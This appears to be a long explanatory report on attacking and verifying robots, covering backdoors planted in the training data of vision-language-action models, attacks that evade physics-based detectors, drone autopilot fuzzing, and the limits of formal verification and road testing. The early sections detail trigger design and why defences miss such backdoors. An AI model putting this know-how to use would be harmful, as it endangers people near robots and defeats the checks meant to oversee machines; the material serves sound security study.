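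An attack that works on one model can also fail on another. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran published attacks on three models under the same conditions. In the simulator, one method of designing a patch to place in the camera's view made OpenVLA fail every time, but made π0-fast, a variant of π0, fail only 25 per cent of the time. A method that added chosen words to the instruction succeeded 79 per cent of the time on OpenVLA and never on π0-fast. Several of these attacks were originally tested only on OpenVLA, so their published success rates are a poor guide to how well they would work on other models a robot maker might use.

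Backdoors carried over much better. The earlier backdoor methods that Li and colleagues tried on π0-fast still succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. This isn't surprising, since a backdoor doesn't depend on a weakness the model already has.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something in particular. Li and colleagues trained models to carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker whenever a certain object was in view and the instruction contained a code word. This worked in 58 per cent of simulated cases on average and in 50 per cent of cases on a real arm. The real arm was supposed to move a blue cup, but the attack aimed to make it throw a piece of fried chicken into a rubbish bin or put the chicken on a plate instead.

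### Triggers that no sensor check would catch

A check on the sensors can't stop a backdoor whose trigger is a correct reading. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the starting position of a robot arm's six joints as the trigger. The researchers altered a tenth of the training examples so that the arm started in a slightly unusual position and then made the opposite of each correct movement. They tested five models on a real, inexpensive arm, with 100 trials for each of five tasks. When the arm started in the trigger position, it failed in 89.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials. Backdoors triggered by a visible object caused failure in only 36 to 76 per cent of trials on the real arm, probably because lighting and camera angle change how an object looks but don't affect joint angles.

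The attack is less practical than it looks from these figures. Someone has to alter the training data and later set the arm to the right position. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician as the attacker, but a technician could already do a lot of damage in other ways. Still, the defences they tried did not stop the attack. Compressing the camera images, for instance, made the model worse at its normal tasks and left the backdoor largely intact, because the trigger wasn't in the images.

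A later paper, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), uses the same kind of trigger but feeds the model the false joint position throughout the task, regardless of the arm's actual position. This attack might be easier to detect, since a camera or a second set of joint sensors could show that the reported position is false.

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, exploit the time between one look at the camera and the next. Many models don't choose each movement separately. They plan a chunk of perhaps 50 small movements from one set of images, and the robot carries out the whole chunk before the model uses new images. If each movement is a change from the last position, the errors add up:

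total error = *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δ*ₖ

where *δ* is the error in one movement and *k* is the number of movements in the chunk. An error of 1 millimetre in each of 50 movements puts the gripper 5 centimetres off. Suppose instead that the model used a new image before each movement and corrected half of the existing error every time. The error would then never exceed 2 millimetres, since at that point each correction removes as much as the next movement adds. The motors' own control loops don't help during a chunk, because they measure how well the arm follows its targets, and here the targets are wrong.

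Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by a small red dot in the camera image. The dot appears only when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of its target, and the arm then drifts to one side. With one altered demonstration per task, the attack made the two models fail about 93 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise complete. It became much more effective when they increased the chunk from one movement to four, which supports their explanation. They tested it only in a simulator.

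The drift begins gradually, so it doesn't cause the sudden jerk that a simple motion check would detect. Averaging several overlapping plans, a common way to smooth a robot's movements, doesn't remove the drift. Averaging ten plans with independent random errors reduces the typical error by a factor of about three, but it doesn't reduce an error that all ten share, such as being 1 millimetre too far to the left.

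### Fewer stages, fewer places to look

None of these experiments compared a vision-language-action model with a modular robot doing the same task under the same attacks, so they can't show whether removing the stages made robots easier to attack. A modular arm with a blinded camera would probably fail too, though it might stop instead of hitting something. Most of the attack success rates also count any failed task, even if the arm only missed a block.

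The evidence that such models are harder to inspect is stronger. *BadVLA* (2025), which describes one of the earlier backdoors, argues that hidden behaviour is a greater risk in these models than in modular systems because these models are hard to interpret. Modular systems can also have backdoors, and Zhang and colleagues list one in a lidar detector. But an engineer can compare that detector's list of objects with the scene and notice that a car is missing. Waymo's mixed design keeps such a list, so it looks like a sensible compromise.

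Ordinary performance tests wouldn't reveal these backdoors. On the real arm, the models with the joint-position backdoor completed at most 4 percentage points fewer normal tasks than the clean ones, a difference that a buyer could easily attribute to chance. Testing every starting position is also impractical, since just ten angles for each of six joints give a million combinations. A tester might still find the trigger by luck, because Guo and colleagues chose one close to the normal starting position so that nobody would notice it.

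## Can attacks on controllers and actuators stay hidden?

Even when a correct sensor reading triggers a backdoor, the wrong movement that follows has physical effects. If an intruder makes one wheel of a delivery robot turn faster than its controller commanded, the robot veers to one side and its position readings stop matching its commands. A physics-based detector is software that checks for this kind of mismatch. Detection doesn't depend on what caused the mismatch, so the software can respond to malware, a jammed wheel or radio interference with a motor. It inevitably misses some attacks, and researchers have worked out exactly which ones for simple machines.

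### Comparing readings with commands

Suppose a robot arm has a shoulder and an elbow that bend in the same plane. The angle *x* of each joint, in degrees away from its resting position, follows

*x*(next) = 0.9 × *x* + *u*

where *u* is the command to that joint's motor. Without a command, the joint loses a tenth of its displacement at every step, as if a weak spring pulled it back. The arm's only sensor is in the hand and measures the hand's tilt, which is the sum of the two joint angles.

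The detector predicts the next reading from its estimate of the arm's state and the commands the controller has sent. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading and raises an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large. If both joints start at 0 and the controller commands 2 for the shoulder and 0 for the elbow, the predicted tilt is 2 degrees. If an attacker adds 1 to the shoulder command on its way to the motor, the reading becomes 3 and the residual is 1.

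Noise makes the residual vary even without an attack. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes a detector whose threshold keeps false alarms below a chosen rate. If the residual is typically 0.2 degrees and the threshold is three times that, noise exceeds it in about 0.27 per cent of checks. At 100 checks a second, that is a false alarm roughly every four seconds. Designers therefore raise the threshold or wait for several large residuals before triggering an alarm, but both make attacks easier to hide.

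The extra room helps an attacker little in this arm. Adding 0.05 to every shoulder command moves the joint by half a degree at most, because the spring stops it there. Slow changes are more dangerous in a machine whose errors accumulate, such as a drone drifting off course. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that residual-based detectors respond well to sudden jumps in a drone's readings but miss slow drift until it has built up enough to affect the state estimate.

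### Two false commands that cancel out

Now suppose the attacker adds 1 to every shoulder command and subtracts 1 from every elbow command. The joints are off by 1 degree in opposite directions after one step, and by 1.9 degrees after two. They approach +10 and −10 degrees, where the pull of the spring balances the false command. The hand's tilt never changes, because the two errors add up to zero. If the arm started straight and level and the upper arm is 30 centimetres long, the hand ends up about 5 centimetres too high. The residual doesn't change, so lowering the threshold wouldn't help.

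The general model extends the one behind the sensor-voting theorem by including commands:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* (*u*(*t*) + *a*(*t*))

*y*(*t*) = *C* *x*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

As before, *x* is the machine's state, *y* is the list of readings, and *e* is what the attacker adds to the readings. *B* describes how the commands *u* move the machine, and *a* is what the attacker adds to the commands. In the arm, *A* multiplies each angle by 0.9, *B* passes each command to its own joint, and *C* adds the two angles.

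*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) calls an attack undetectable if the machine could have produced the same readings in normal operation, possibly from a different starting state. A better detector wouldn't help, because any detector has only the readings, the commands and its model of the machine. The attack on the arm meets a stricter condition, because the readings are exactly what they would have been without it. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) calls such attacks perfectly undetectable.

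A second sensor on the shoulder exposes the attack at the first step, when it reads 1 instead of 0. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing different values, because the false shoulder command must be zero to keep the shoulder reading correct, and the false elbow command must then be zero to keep the tilt correct.

The same reasoning applies to larger machines. Each corrupted actuator gives the attacker a number to choose, and each trustworthy sensor output gives an equation those numbers must satisfy to keep that output unchanged. If the corrupted actuators outnumber the trustworthy sensor outputs, there are more numbers than equations, so there is always a solution other than all zeros, which is an undetectable attack. *A Graph Theoretic Characterization of Perfect Attackability and Detection* (Weerakkody, Liu and colleagues, 2015) gives the corresponding condition for ruling out such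 attacks, which requires at least as many sensors as signals the attacker controls. Having enough sensors isn't sufficient, though, since a second tilt sensor in the hand would satisfy the count without exposing anything.

Fawzi and colleagues showed that software can correct for an attack, rather than just detect it, only if the total number of corrupted sensors and actuators is less than half the number of sensors.

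A humanoid with 56 motors and an angle sensor in every joint would easily pass the count, as long as the attacker couldn't change the angle readings. But a joint's motor and sensor may share a circuit board. Suppose an intruder takes over ten such boards, and the only other sensor that responds to those joints is a six-output motion sensor in the torso. The ten false commands have to satisfy only six equations, so the intruder can move the joints in ways that the torso sensor won't register. A camera pointed at the arms could still expose this, if the software compares the camera's images with the commands.

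### How many parts an attacker needs

Milošević and colleagues use this theory to score each actuator by the smallest number of parts an attacker must corrupt to misuse it and stay perfectly undetectable. With only the tilt sensor, the shoulder motor scores 2, because the attacker also needs either the elbow motor or the sensor. Adding the shoulder sensor raises the shoulder motor's score to 3 but leaves the elbow motor's at 2, because an attacker who controls the elbow motor and the tilt sensor doesn't affect the shoulder reading.

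Milošević and colleagues proved that adding a sensor never lowers any actuator's score and that adding an actuator never raises one. An attack-surface total treats sensors in almost the opposite way, because a new sensor can only increase it. The proof supports the case for more sensors, at least for detecting attacks on actuators. It also supports concerns about complexity where actuators are added, because each extra one may give an attacker another way to cancel a visible effect.

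Calculating the score is NP-hard, so large machines need an approximation. The score can also change abruptly when the model changes slightly. In one example, an actuator influences a protected sensor only slightly, with a coefficient of 0.01, and no perfectly undetectable attack on the actuator exists. If the coefficient is zero, an attacker can make such an attack with that actuator alone. On a real machine, noise might hide the slight influence anyway. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) calculates the score from recorded commands and readings, which would help a designer who doesn't have an accurate model.

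The attacker also needs an accurate model of the joints. If the elbow keeps 0.88 of its displacement at each step instead of the assumed 0.9, the false commands drive the joints to +10 and −8.3 degrees, and the hand ends up tilted by 1.7 degrees, which the detector could notice. Real joints wear, warm up and carry different loads, so perfect cancellation is harder to achieve on a real machine than in a calculation.

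On some machines, an attacker can carry out an attack by falsifying only the commands, even when there are enough sensors. In this zero-dynamics attack, described by Teixeira and colleagues, the attacker multiplies the false command by a fixed factor at each step, and its effects on the readings cancel out inside the machine. The attack leaves a small trace at the start because the machine's true state doesn't quite match the one the attack assumes. It dies out if the factor is below 1, but with a factor of 1.1, a false command of 0.01 grows to more than 1 in 49 steps. The attacker doesn't have to read any signals but must know the machine's dynamics exactly.

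### Changing the readings as well

A replay attack needs much less knowledge. The attacker records the sensor readings during normal operation, then plays them back while tampering with the machine. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known example. Teixeira and colleagues note that an attacker who controls all the readings can do this without any model of the machine. An attacker who controls only some of them has to keep the physical effects from showing up in the rest.

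A controller can expose a replay by adding small random test signals to its commands. The arm's hand should tilt slightly in response to each signal, but a recording contains only the responses to earlier signals. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that test signals don't expose every attack. Suppose an attacker adds 1 to the shoulder command and subtracts 1 from the elbow command, so the two changes cancel and the hand's tilt stays the same. If the controller adds 0.1 to the shoulder command as a test, the hand tilts by 0.1 degrees, just as it would without the attack.

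The covert attack is the hardest to detect, because the attacker changes the commands, calculates the effect on each sensor reading and subtracts it. For example, they could add 1 to the shoulder command only, then subtract 1, 1.9 and 2.71 degrees from successive tilt readings. The shoulder sensor helps only if the attacker can't subtract the same amounts from its readings too.

Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, showed that a covert attacker needs a model of the machine but not of its controller. The controller still gets the responses it expects, including to wind or other disturbances, so test signals don't reveal the attack. In a simulation of two irrigation canals, the attacker kept the water level in one canal 10 centimetres below the controller's target. The largest visible sign was a 3-centimetre change in a reading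 from the other canal for ten minutes at the start of the attack. Smith thought noise and small changes in flow would hide it.

Some robots make covert attacks easier because their movements are symmetrical. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (Ueda and Kwon, 2024) describes attacks on a two-wheeled robot that a remote computer steers over a network. An attacker can reverse every turn command and mirror the reported path, so the robot turns right when commanded to turn left, but the computer receives the path it expected. Doubling the speed and halving the reported distance works similarly. The attacker doesn't need to know the controller's settings or calculate the robot's response in advance. Ueda and Kwon tested the attacks on a TurtleBot 3, a small research robot.

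Their proposed defence calculates a signature from the robot's state, using a formula that mirroring and scaling would disturb. They don't claim it is permanently secure, because an attacker might work out the formula. Authenticating the messages between robot and computer would be a more direct defence, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had already taken over the robot's own computer.

### Detectors on real and simulated vehicles

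*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes an early, successful test of an attack detector on a real robot, a small wheeled Khepera with an indoor positioning system, wheel sensors and a lidar. The software assumes that each sensor in turn is the one to trust, and uses it to estimate the robot's movement and the commands its wheels actually carried out. It then checks which assumption fits the data best. This lets it detect false readings even when two of the three sensors are wrong, a case in which a majority vote could fail.

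They ran the robot 20 times, 11 of them with attacks that included malicious code, false position signals and a jammed wheel. The false alarm rate averaged 0.86 per cent and the missed detection rate 0.97 per cent. Detection took an average of 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for actuator attacks. Much of the delay was deliberate. To avoid reacting to brief faults, the software waited for two positive results in a row for sensors, or three out of six for actuators.

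A slow robot moves only a short distance in 0.61 seconds, but a car at 72 kilometres an hour travels 12 metres. Guo and colleagues expect shorter delays on faster machines, whose control loops also run faster. Even so, an attacker who wants to cause a single violent movement may not need to hide. Staying hidden is more useful for damage that builds up gradually, as it did in Stuxnet's centrifuges.

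The attacks in these runs were also barely disguised. One suddenly shifted the reported position by 7 centimetres. Guo and colleagues estimated that an attacker could stay unnoticed only by keeping position shifts below 2 centimetres and changes in wheel speed below 6 millimetres a second. They argue that the robot's controller would stop such small errors from accumulating. This is plausible as long as the controller has one good position reading. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a similar detector that worked on two mobile robots, again with little delay.

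As in the tests of sensor fusion, defences do much worse against attackers who design their signals to evade them. In the simulations of *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a residual-based detector caught only 13 to 15 per cent of attack instances on a vehicle's actuators. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports detection rates of 0.1 per cent for detectors that monitored only the attacked signal and about 25 per cent for those that compared several signals. Comparing signals helped for the same reason the shoulder sensor helped with the arm.

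### Interference between controller and motor

An attacker may be able to change a command without breaking into any computer, by interfering with the signal that carries it. Many small motors are controlled by the length of electrical pulses. A typical model-aircraft servo, a motor that turns to a set angle, receives pulses between 1 and 2 milliseconds long. If that range covers 90 degrees, interference that lengthens each pulse by 0.1 milliseconds shifts the servo's angle by 9 degrees.

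Gökçen Yılmaz Dayanıklı and colleagues (2022), in *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators*, showed that radio-frequency interference in the wiring can alter the pulses a controller sends to an actuator. Some of their signals stopped a servo from following its controller, and others let the researchers turn it. The pulses contain no password or signature that the servo could check.

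In the model, this interference is *a*, the false addition to the command. The controller's record of what it sent remains correct, so a detector can compare that record with what the machine did. But many cheap servos don't report their angle, so the effect may not show until the aircraft banks or turns. An angle sensor on the servo would reveal it sooner. Shielded wiring would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need more power or a closer position.

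### Settings that make a controller unstable

A physics-based detector, which compares commands with readings, misses bad commands that the motors carry out correctly. Suppose the shoulder's controller commands −1.2 times the joint's angle, to bring it back to zero. Each angle is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 times the last one, so an error of 1 degree almost disappears in two steps. If someone changes the setting from 1.2 to 2, the factor becomes −1.1. The joint then swings from side to side, a tenth further each time, and the 1-degree error grows to almost 11 degrees after 25 steps. The residual stays at zero because the joint responds to each command exactly as the model predicts. A runtime monitor with a limit on the angle would catch this.

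Drone autopilots have many settings of this kind, which an operator can change by radio. Taegyu Kim and colleagues (2019) built *RVFuzzer* to find dangerous values for these settings in ArduPilot and PX4. It changes settings, flies a simulated vehicle and checks whether the vehicle becomes unstable or strays from its path, then uses the result to choose the next values. It found 89 flaws, 87 of them previously unknown. In some cases the autopilot accepted values outside the documented range, and in others the range itself included unsafe values. An attacker who can send the drone commands could exploit such a flaw with a single message that looks like an ordinary adjustment.

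Instability is only one kind of failure, so *PGFuzz*, by Hyungsub Kim and colleagues (2021), checks whether a drone follows written rules instead. Under one rule, a drone must not release its parachute while climbing. PGFuzz measures how close a simulated drone is to breaking a rule and favours commands, settings and conditions that bring it closer. When used to check three autopilots against 56 rules, it found 156 previously unknown bugs, and the developers acknowledged 106 of them.

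These numbers support the complaint that testing falls behind as the number of settings grows, since both autopilots in the first study were already widely used. But they are counts of flaws found in simulation, not successful attacks, and an attacker would still need a way to send commands. Many of the flaws are also simple to fix by making the program reject values it shouldn't accept.

### Two controllers, one actuator

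Controllers can also destabilise a machine even when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose an engineer adds a backup controller to the shoulder, with the same safe setting of 1.2, and both controllers send commands to the motor all the time. Either would bring the joint back to zero by itself, but together they command −2.4 times the angle. The factor becomes 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5, so an error of 1 degree grows to over 11 degrees in six steps. Testing each controller alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

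Controllers with different goals need a rule for which one takes priority. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported that Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the brake module had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both commanded braking, and partly because their radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other.

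Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with its system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The conflict over the brakes didn't cause the crash, which the board blamed mainly on the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. But avoiding that conflict had meant switching off a system that would probably have saved the pedestrian's life. Uber later changed its radar frequency and agreed priorities with Volvo so that both systems could stay on.

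A priority rule resolves conflicts between controllers, but if emergency braking always takes priority, an attacker can stop the car by fooling that system alone. A physics-based detector wouldn't raise an alarm, because the brakes would be doing what a legitimate controller commanded.

### Less studied than sensors

Researchers have paid much less attention to actuators than to sensors. Zacchia Lun, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, classified 118 studies of attacks and defences for computer-controlled physical systems. Of these, 100 (85 per cent) considered sensors and 33 (28 per cent) considered actuators. Sixty-two considered only sensors. More than half of the 118 dealt only with power grids, while six covered ground vehicles and five aircraft, so these figures are weak evidence about robots.

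It isn't clear whether the imbalance is still as large, because no later study seems to have repeated the count in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' review covered only sensor attacks, so it can't settle the question. The many attacks on action interfaces in Liu and colleagues' count suggest more interest in the output side than in 2016, although such attacks usually change the commands the software sends, not how the motor carries them out.

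## Can the whole machine be verified?

Researchers can work out exactly which attacks on a two-jointed arm will go undetected, because one short formula describes how the arm moves. Verifying a complete robotaxi or humanoid robot would mean proving that it stays safe from every possible starting state and in every situation it might meet. Nobody seems to have done this for either machine, and road tests are a poor substitute for proof. The calculations for such a proof grow enormously with the number of moving parts, and nobody can state precisely what a camera network ought to do.

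### Smooth motion and sudden switches

A landing drone descends smoothly until it touches the ground. Then its motors cut out, and different equations describe its motion. Mathematicians call a machine like this a hybrid system. Its description lists its modes, the equations of motion in each mode, and the conditions for switching between modes. The reachability question is whether the system can ever get from an allowed starting state to an unsafe one.

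In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and three colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every hybrid system, whether the system will reach a certain mode. This is true even if all the variables rise and fall at constant rates, because such a system can imitate a computer. Suppose it stores the whole number *n* as a length of 1/2ⁿ metres, so that 3 is 12.5 centimetres. A sequence of modes can halve the length, which adds 1 to the number, or double it, which subtracts 1. With two numbers stored this way and enough modes, the system can run any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine whether the system would reach a certain mode could therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

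This result is about hybrid systems in general, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. A real machine also can't store the number 100 in the way described above, because 1/2¹⁰⁰ metres is far smaller than an atom. In 2012 Sicun Gao and colleagues showed that an algorithm can answer the question if the analyst limits the time and accepts a small, stated error in the numbers.

Xiang and colleagues give a standard example, a car approaching an obstacle. Its controller runs at least once every *ε* seconds, and each time it either accelerates at *A* or brakes at *B*. It may accelerate only if

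2 × *B* × *d* > *v*² + (*A* + *B*) × (*A* × *ε*² + 2 × *v* × *ε*)

where *d* is the gap and *v* the speed. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, acceleration of 2 and a controller that runs ten times a second, the gap has to exceed 36.0 metres. The car needs 33.3 metres to stop, and the other 2.7 allow for what it does before the controller runs again. With a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, an analyst can prove that a car that starts with enough room to stop and follows this rule never reaches the obstacle. The proof covers every speed, gap and braking strength at once.

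### The cost of more variables

The car's motion involves only its speed and its gap. A drone has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. Dividing the range of each variable into ten intervals gives 10¹² combinations (cells) to check. A computer that checked a million cells a second would finish in under twelve days, but the grid would be very coarse, with cells 10 metres wide in a field 100 metres wide. A humanoid with 30 joints has 60 variables, two for each joint, which makes 10⁶⁰ cells. The same computer would need 10⁵⁴ seconds to check them, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

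Better methods track whole ranges of states instead of using a grid. For example, a joint might keep 0.9 of its angle at each step, while commands and disturbances together add at most 0.05 degrees either way. If the angle starts between −1 and 1 degree, the next angle must lie between −0.95 and 0.95. That is inside the original range, so the joint can never leave it. This calculation covers infinitely many states and unlimited time. Practical tools do something similar in many dimensions by calculating a shape that encloses every state the machine could reach next. The shape is usually somewhat too large, so a tool may fail to prove that a safe machine is safe, but if it works correctly it won't pass an unsafe one.

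How large a system these tools can analyse depends heavily on its equations. In 2019 Stanley Bak and colleagues analysed a system with a billion variables, but it was linear, meaning that effects are proportional to causes, and its structure suited their method. SpaceEx, a tool from 2011, can handle over 100 variables when the machine switches between linear modes. A flying drone is nonlinear. The drone problem in ARCH, an annual competition for such tools, has 12 variables, and the best tools take seconds to prove that the drone will climb one metre and settle there. The proof covers only this short manoeuvre, from a limited range of starting states.

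A learned controller makes the problem even harder. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes control tasks with two to six variables that require a proof for the machine's entire range of states.

A humanoid also has more modes than a drone. If each of its two feet and ten fingertips is either touching something or not, there are 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, and the forces on the robot differ in each. Today's tools are therefore far from able to formally verify a humanoid that walks and handles objects, even assuming every motor and sensor works perfectly.

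### Proofs about neural networks

A common type of artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Each neuron has two cases, so a network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete. As with the search for corrupted sensors, no known method is always fast, although it is quick to check whether a particular input makes the network break a requirement.

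Good tools skip most of the combinations by splitting a problem only where a quick calculation can't prove the requirement. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs *x* when *x* is positive, and another outputs −*x* when *x* is negative. Each outputs zero otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. The requirement is that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, so the quick calculation shows only that the result is at most 2, which is not enough to prove the requirement. The tool then splits the problem at *x* = 0. On either side, one of the neurons outputs zero, so the result is at most 1, which is within the limit.

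Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94 per cent. A task also counts as solved when the tool finds an input that breaks the requirement, which happened in 1,182 of them. Progress has been fast. One set of tasks uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Early attempts took from seconds to days for each task, and some never finished, whereas the organisers now allow 116 seconds.

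The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while OpenVLA, one of the vision-language-action models that researchers have attacked, has about 7 billion, roughly 50 times as many. OpenVLA is a transformer, and the gap is even wider for the competition's transformers, which classify images and have at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers had to simplify them to make them verifiable, and they classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

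A network can be hard to verify even when its size is manageable. The network that keeps Figure's robot balanced has 10 million parameters, well within the competition's range. But the obvious requirement is that the robot doesn't fall over, which depends on the motion of the whole body as well as on the network.

### What it means to see a pedestrian

All these tools need a requirement written in numbers. Engineers can easily write one for a brake command that must never exceed its limit. To write one for a network that must detect every pedestrian, they would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and they use the network because they can't write that definition.

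So researchers usually take an image that the network classifies correctly and prove only that the answer stays the same as long as no colour value changes by more than a small amount. For the competition's transformers, that amount is one step on a scale of 255. Each proof therefore covers only one image and near-identical copies of it. A pedestrian who moves an arm can change many pixels by far more, and the proof doesn't cover the resulting image.

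Larger changes are much harder to cover. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained networks specifically to make such proofs easier. One of them, trained for changes of up to two steps, classified 84 per cent of its test images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 66 per cent. For a network of the same design trained for eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Another set of tasks in Ladner and colleagues' competition concerns indoor robots whose camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

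Two other sets of tasks come closer to what a car needs. In one, a small object detector has to keep reporting the same object, with enough confidence, when the image changes slightly. In the other, one network draws a vehicle at a given distance, using four more numbers to control the surroundings, and another network has to estimate that distance correctly for a whole range of such drawings. This replaces thousands of pixels with five numbers, but the proof covers only scenes that the drawing network can produce. That network probably never learned to draw scenes containing a printed object designed to fool a detector.

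### 275 million miles

If engineers can't prove that a robotaxi is safe, they can drive it and count the accidents. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far it would have to go. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a robotaxi had the same rate, *r*, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*r* × *n*). To be 95 per cent confident that the robotaxi is better than this, the chance has to fall to 5 per cent, so

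*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

and nobody may die in the meantime. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent takes much longer. It requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 11 per cent chance of covering 200 million miles without a death, so even a record with no deaths wouldn't be enough yet. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the death still counts in this comparison because the death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of blame. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

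Death rates take many miles to test because deaths are rare. Injuries are more common, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers could detect large differences after 56.7 million miles. But all these calculations assume that the car stays the same. If the 300 or so newest Waymo cars each drove 150 miles a day, they would need nearly 17 years to cover 275 million miles between them, and the company will surely change their software many times before then.

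An attacker undermines the calculation in a different way, because the calculation assumes that the miles driven so far are a fair sample of the miles to come. Suppose a certain combination of glare, road markings and a reflective sign makes the car swerve, and that it occurs by chance once in a billion miles. The chance of meeting it in 200 million miles is 18 per cent. Someone who discovers the combination can set it up at a junction repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary driving no longer protects the car.

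### Splitting the proof into parts

Those who think a whole machine can be verified plan to check it one part at a time. They give each part a contract, which lists what the part guarantees and what it assumes about the others. A car's perception software, for example, might guarantee that its distances are accurate to within 1 metre. The planner guarantees to start braking in time to avoid an obstacle, assuming that the distances are that accurate and that the brakes can slow the car at 6 metres per second squared. The brake unit guarantees that deceleration, assuming a dry road. Engineers verify each part against its own contract, and a short final proof shows that the contracts together keep the car from hitting the obstacle.

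Verifying the parts separately can save a lot of work. If the drone's twelve variables split neatly into three groups of four, three grids with ten values per variable have 30,000 cells in total, compared with 10¹² for a single grid. Engineers who replace the camera only need to show that the new one meets the old contract. The rebuilt helicopter that kept flying with hackers in its camera software relied on a similar idea, since its designers could prove what each partition could not do.

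The parts of a robot often don't separate so neatly. When a humanoid swings an arm, the motion pushes on its torso, so the torso's contract has to assume a limit on that push. A high limit may make the proof impossible, while a low one may rule out useful movements. The assumptions can also be circular. If the arm's proof assumes the torso is steady and the torso's proof assumes the arm pushes only lightly, both parts could fail together without contradicting either proof. Engineers get around this by showing that if both parts have met their contracts so far, each will meet its contract in the next time step.

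Ma and colleagues warned that safe layers can add up to an unsafe machine. Contracts can also address this problem, but only if someone thinks of the right contract. For the robot carrying hot oil, the controller's contract would need to limit sudden movements when the pan is full.

An attack breaks an assumption that the verification relies on. If a laser makes the car's lidar wrong by 10 metres, the contract that limits its error to 1 metre no longer holds, and neither does anything that depends on it. The contracts still give defenders a list of assumptions to protect, and they can also allow for attacks of a limited size. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that has to start braking at least 40 metres from an obstacle and normally starts at 60. An attacker who can shift the distance reading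 by 10 metres without being noticed delays the braking to 50 metres. The car is still safe, but it has lost half of its 20-metre margin. A designer could use such figures to compare two versions of a car before building either.

### Searching for failures

It takes less work to look for failures in simulation and fix them. The engineer chooses a score, such as the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian during a run. A search program then varies the pedestrian's speed, the height of the sun and the position of a parked van, and keeps the changes that shrink the gap. If one combination in a million leads to a collision, random testing needs about 3 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A search guided by the score may need far fewer. RVFuzzer and PGFuzz found their drone bugs in a similar way.

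Results from the neural network competition give some idea of how much easier it is to find failures than to rule them out. One entrant, SuperSimple, a basic tool written as a baseline, found 1,007 inputs that broke a requirement, compared with the winner's 1,182. But it proved only 544 requirements, while the winner proved 1,982. SuperSimple attempted fewer kinds of task, which explains some of the difference, but presumably not why it trailed by so much more in proofs.

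For security, this kind of search is better evidence than ordinary mileage because it looks for the worst conditions, as an attacker would. But a search that finds nothing may have stopped too soon, and the simulator may not match the real world, as the tests of π0 on a real arm showed.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the strongest objection to large proofs was the labour they required, which for the seL4 operating system kernel came to decades of work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers and AI agents verified another kernel, xv6, in 102 days.

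The kernel, xv6, is a teaching system that wasn't designed to be verified, and the proof extends to the bytes of the compiled program. Claude Code wrote the proofs. The researchers planned the overall argument and helped design the intermediate steps, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. They didn't have to read the proofs because Rocq, a proof checker, verified them. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

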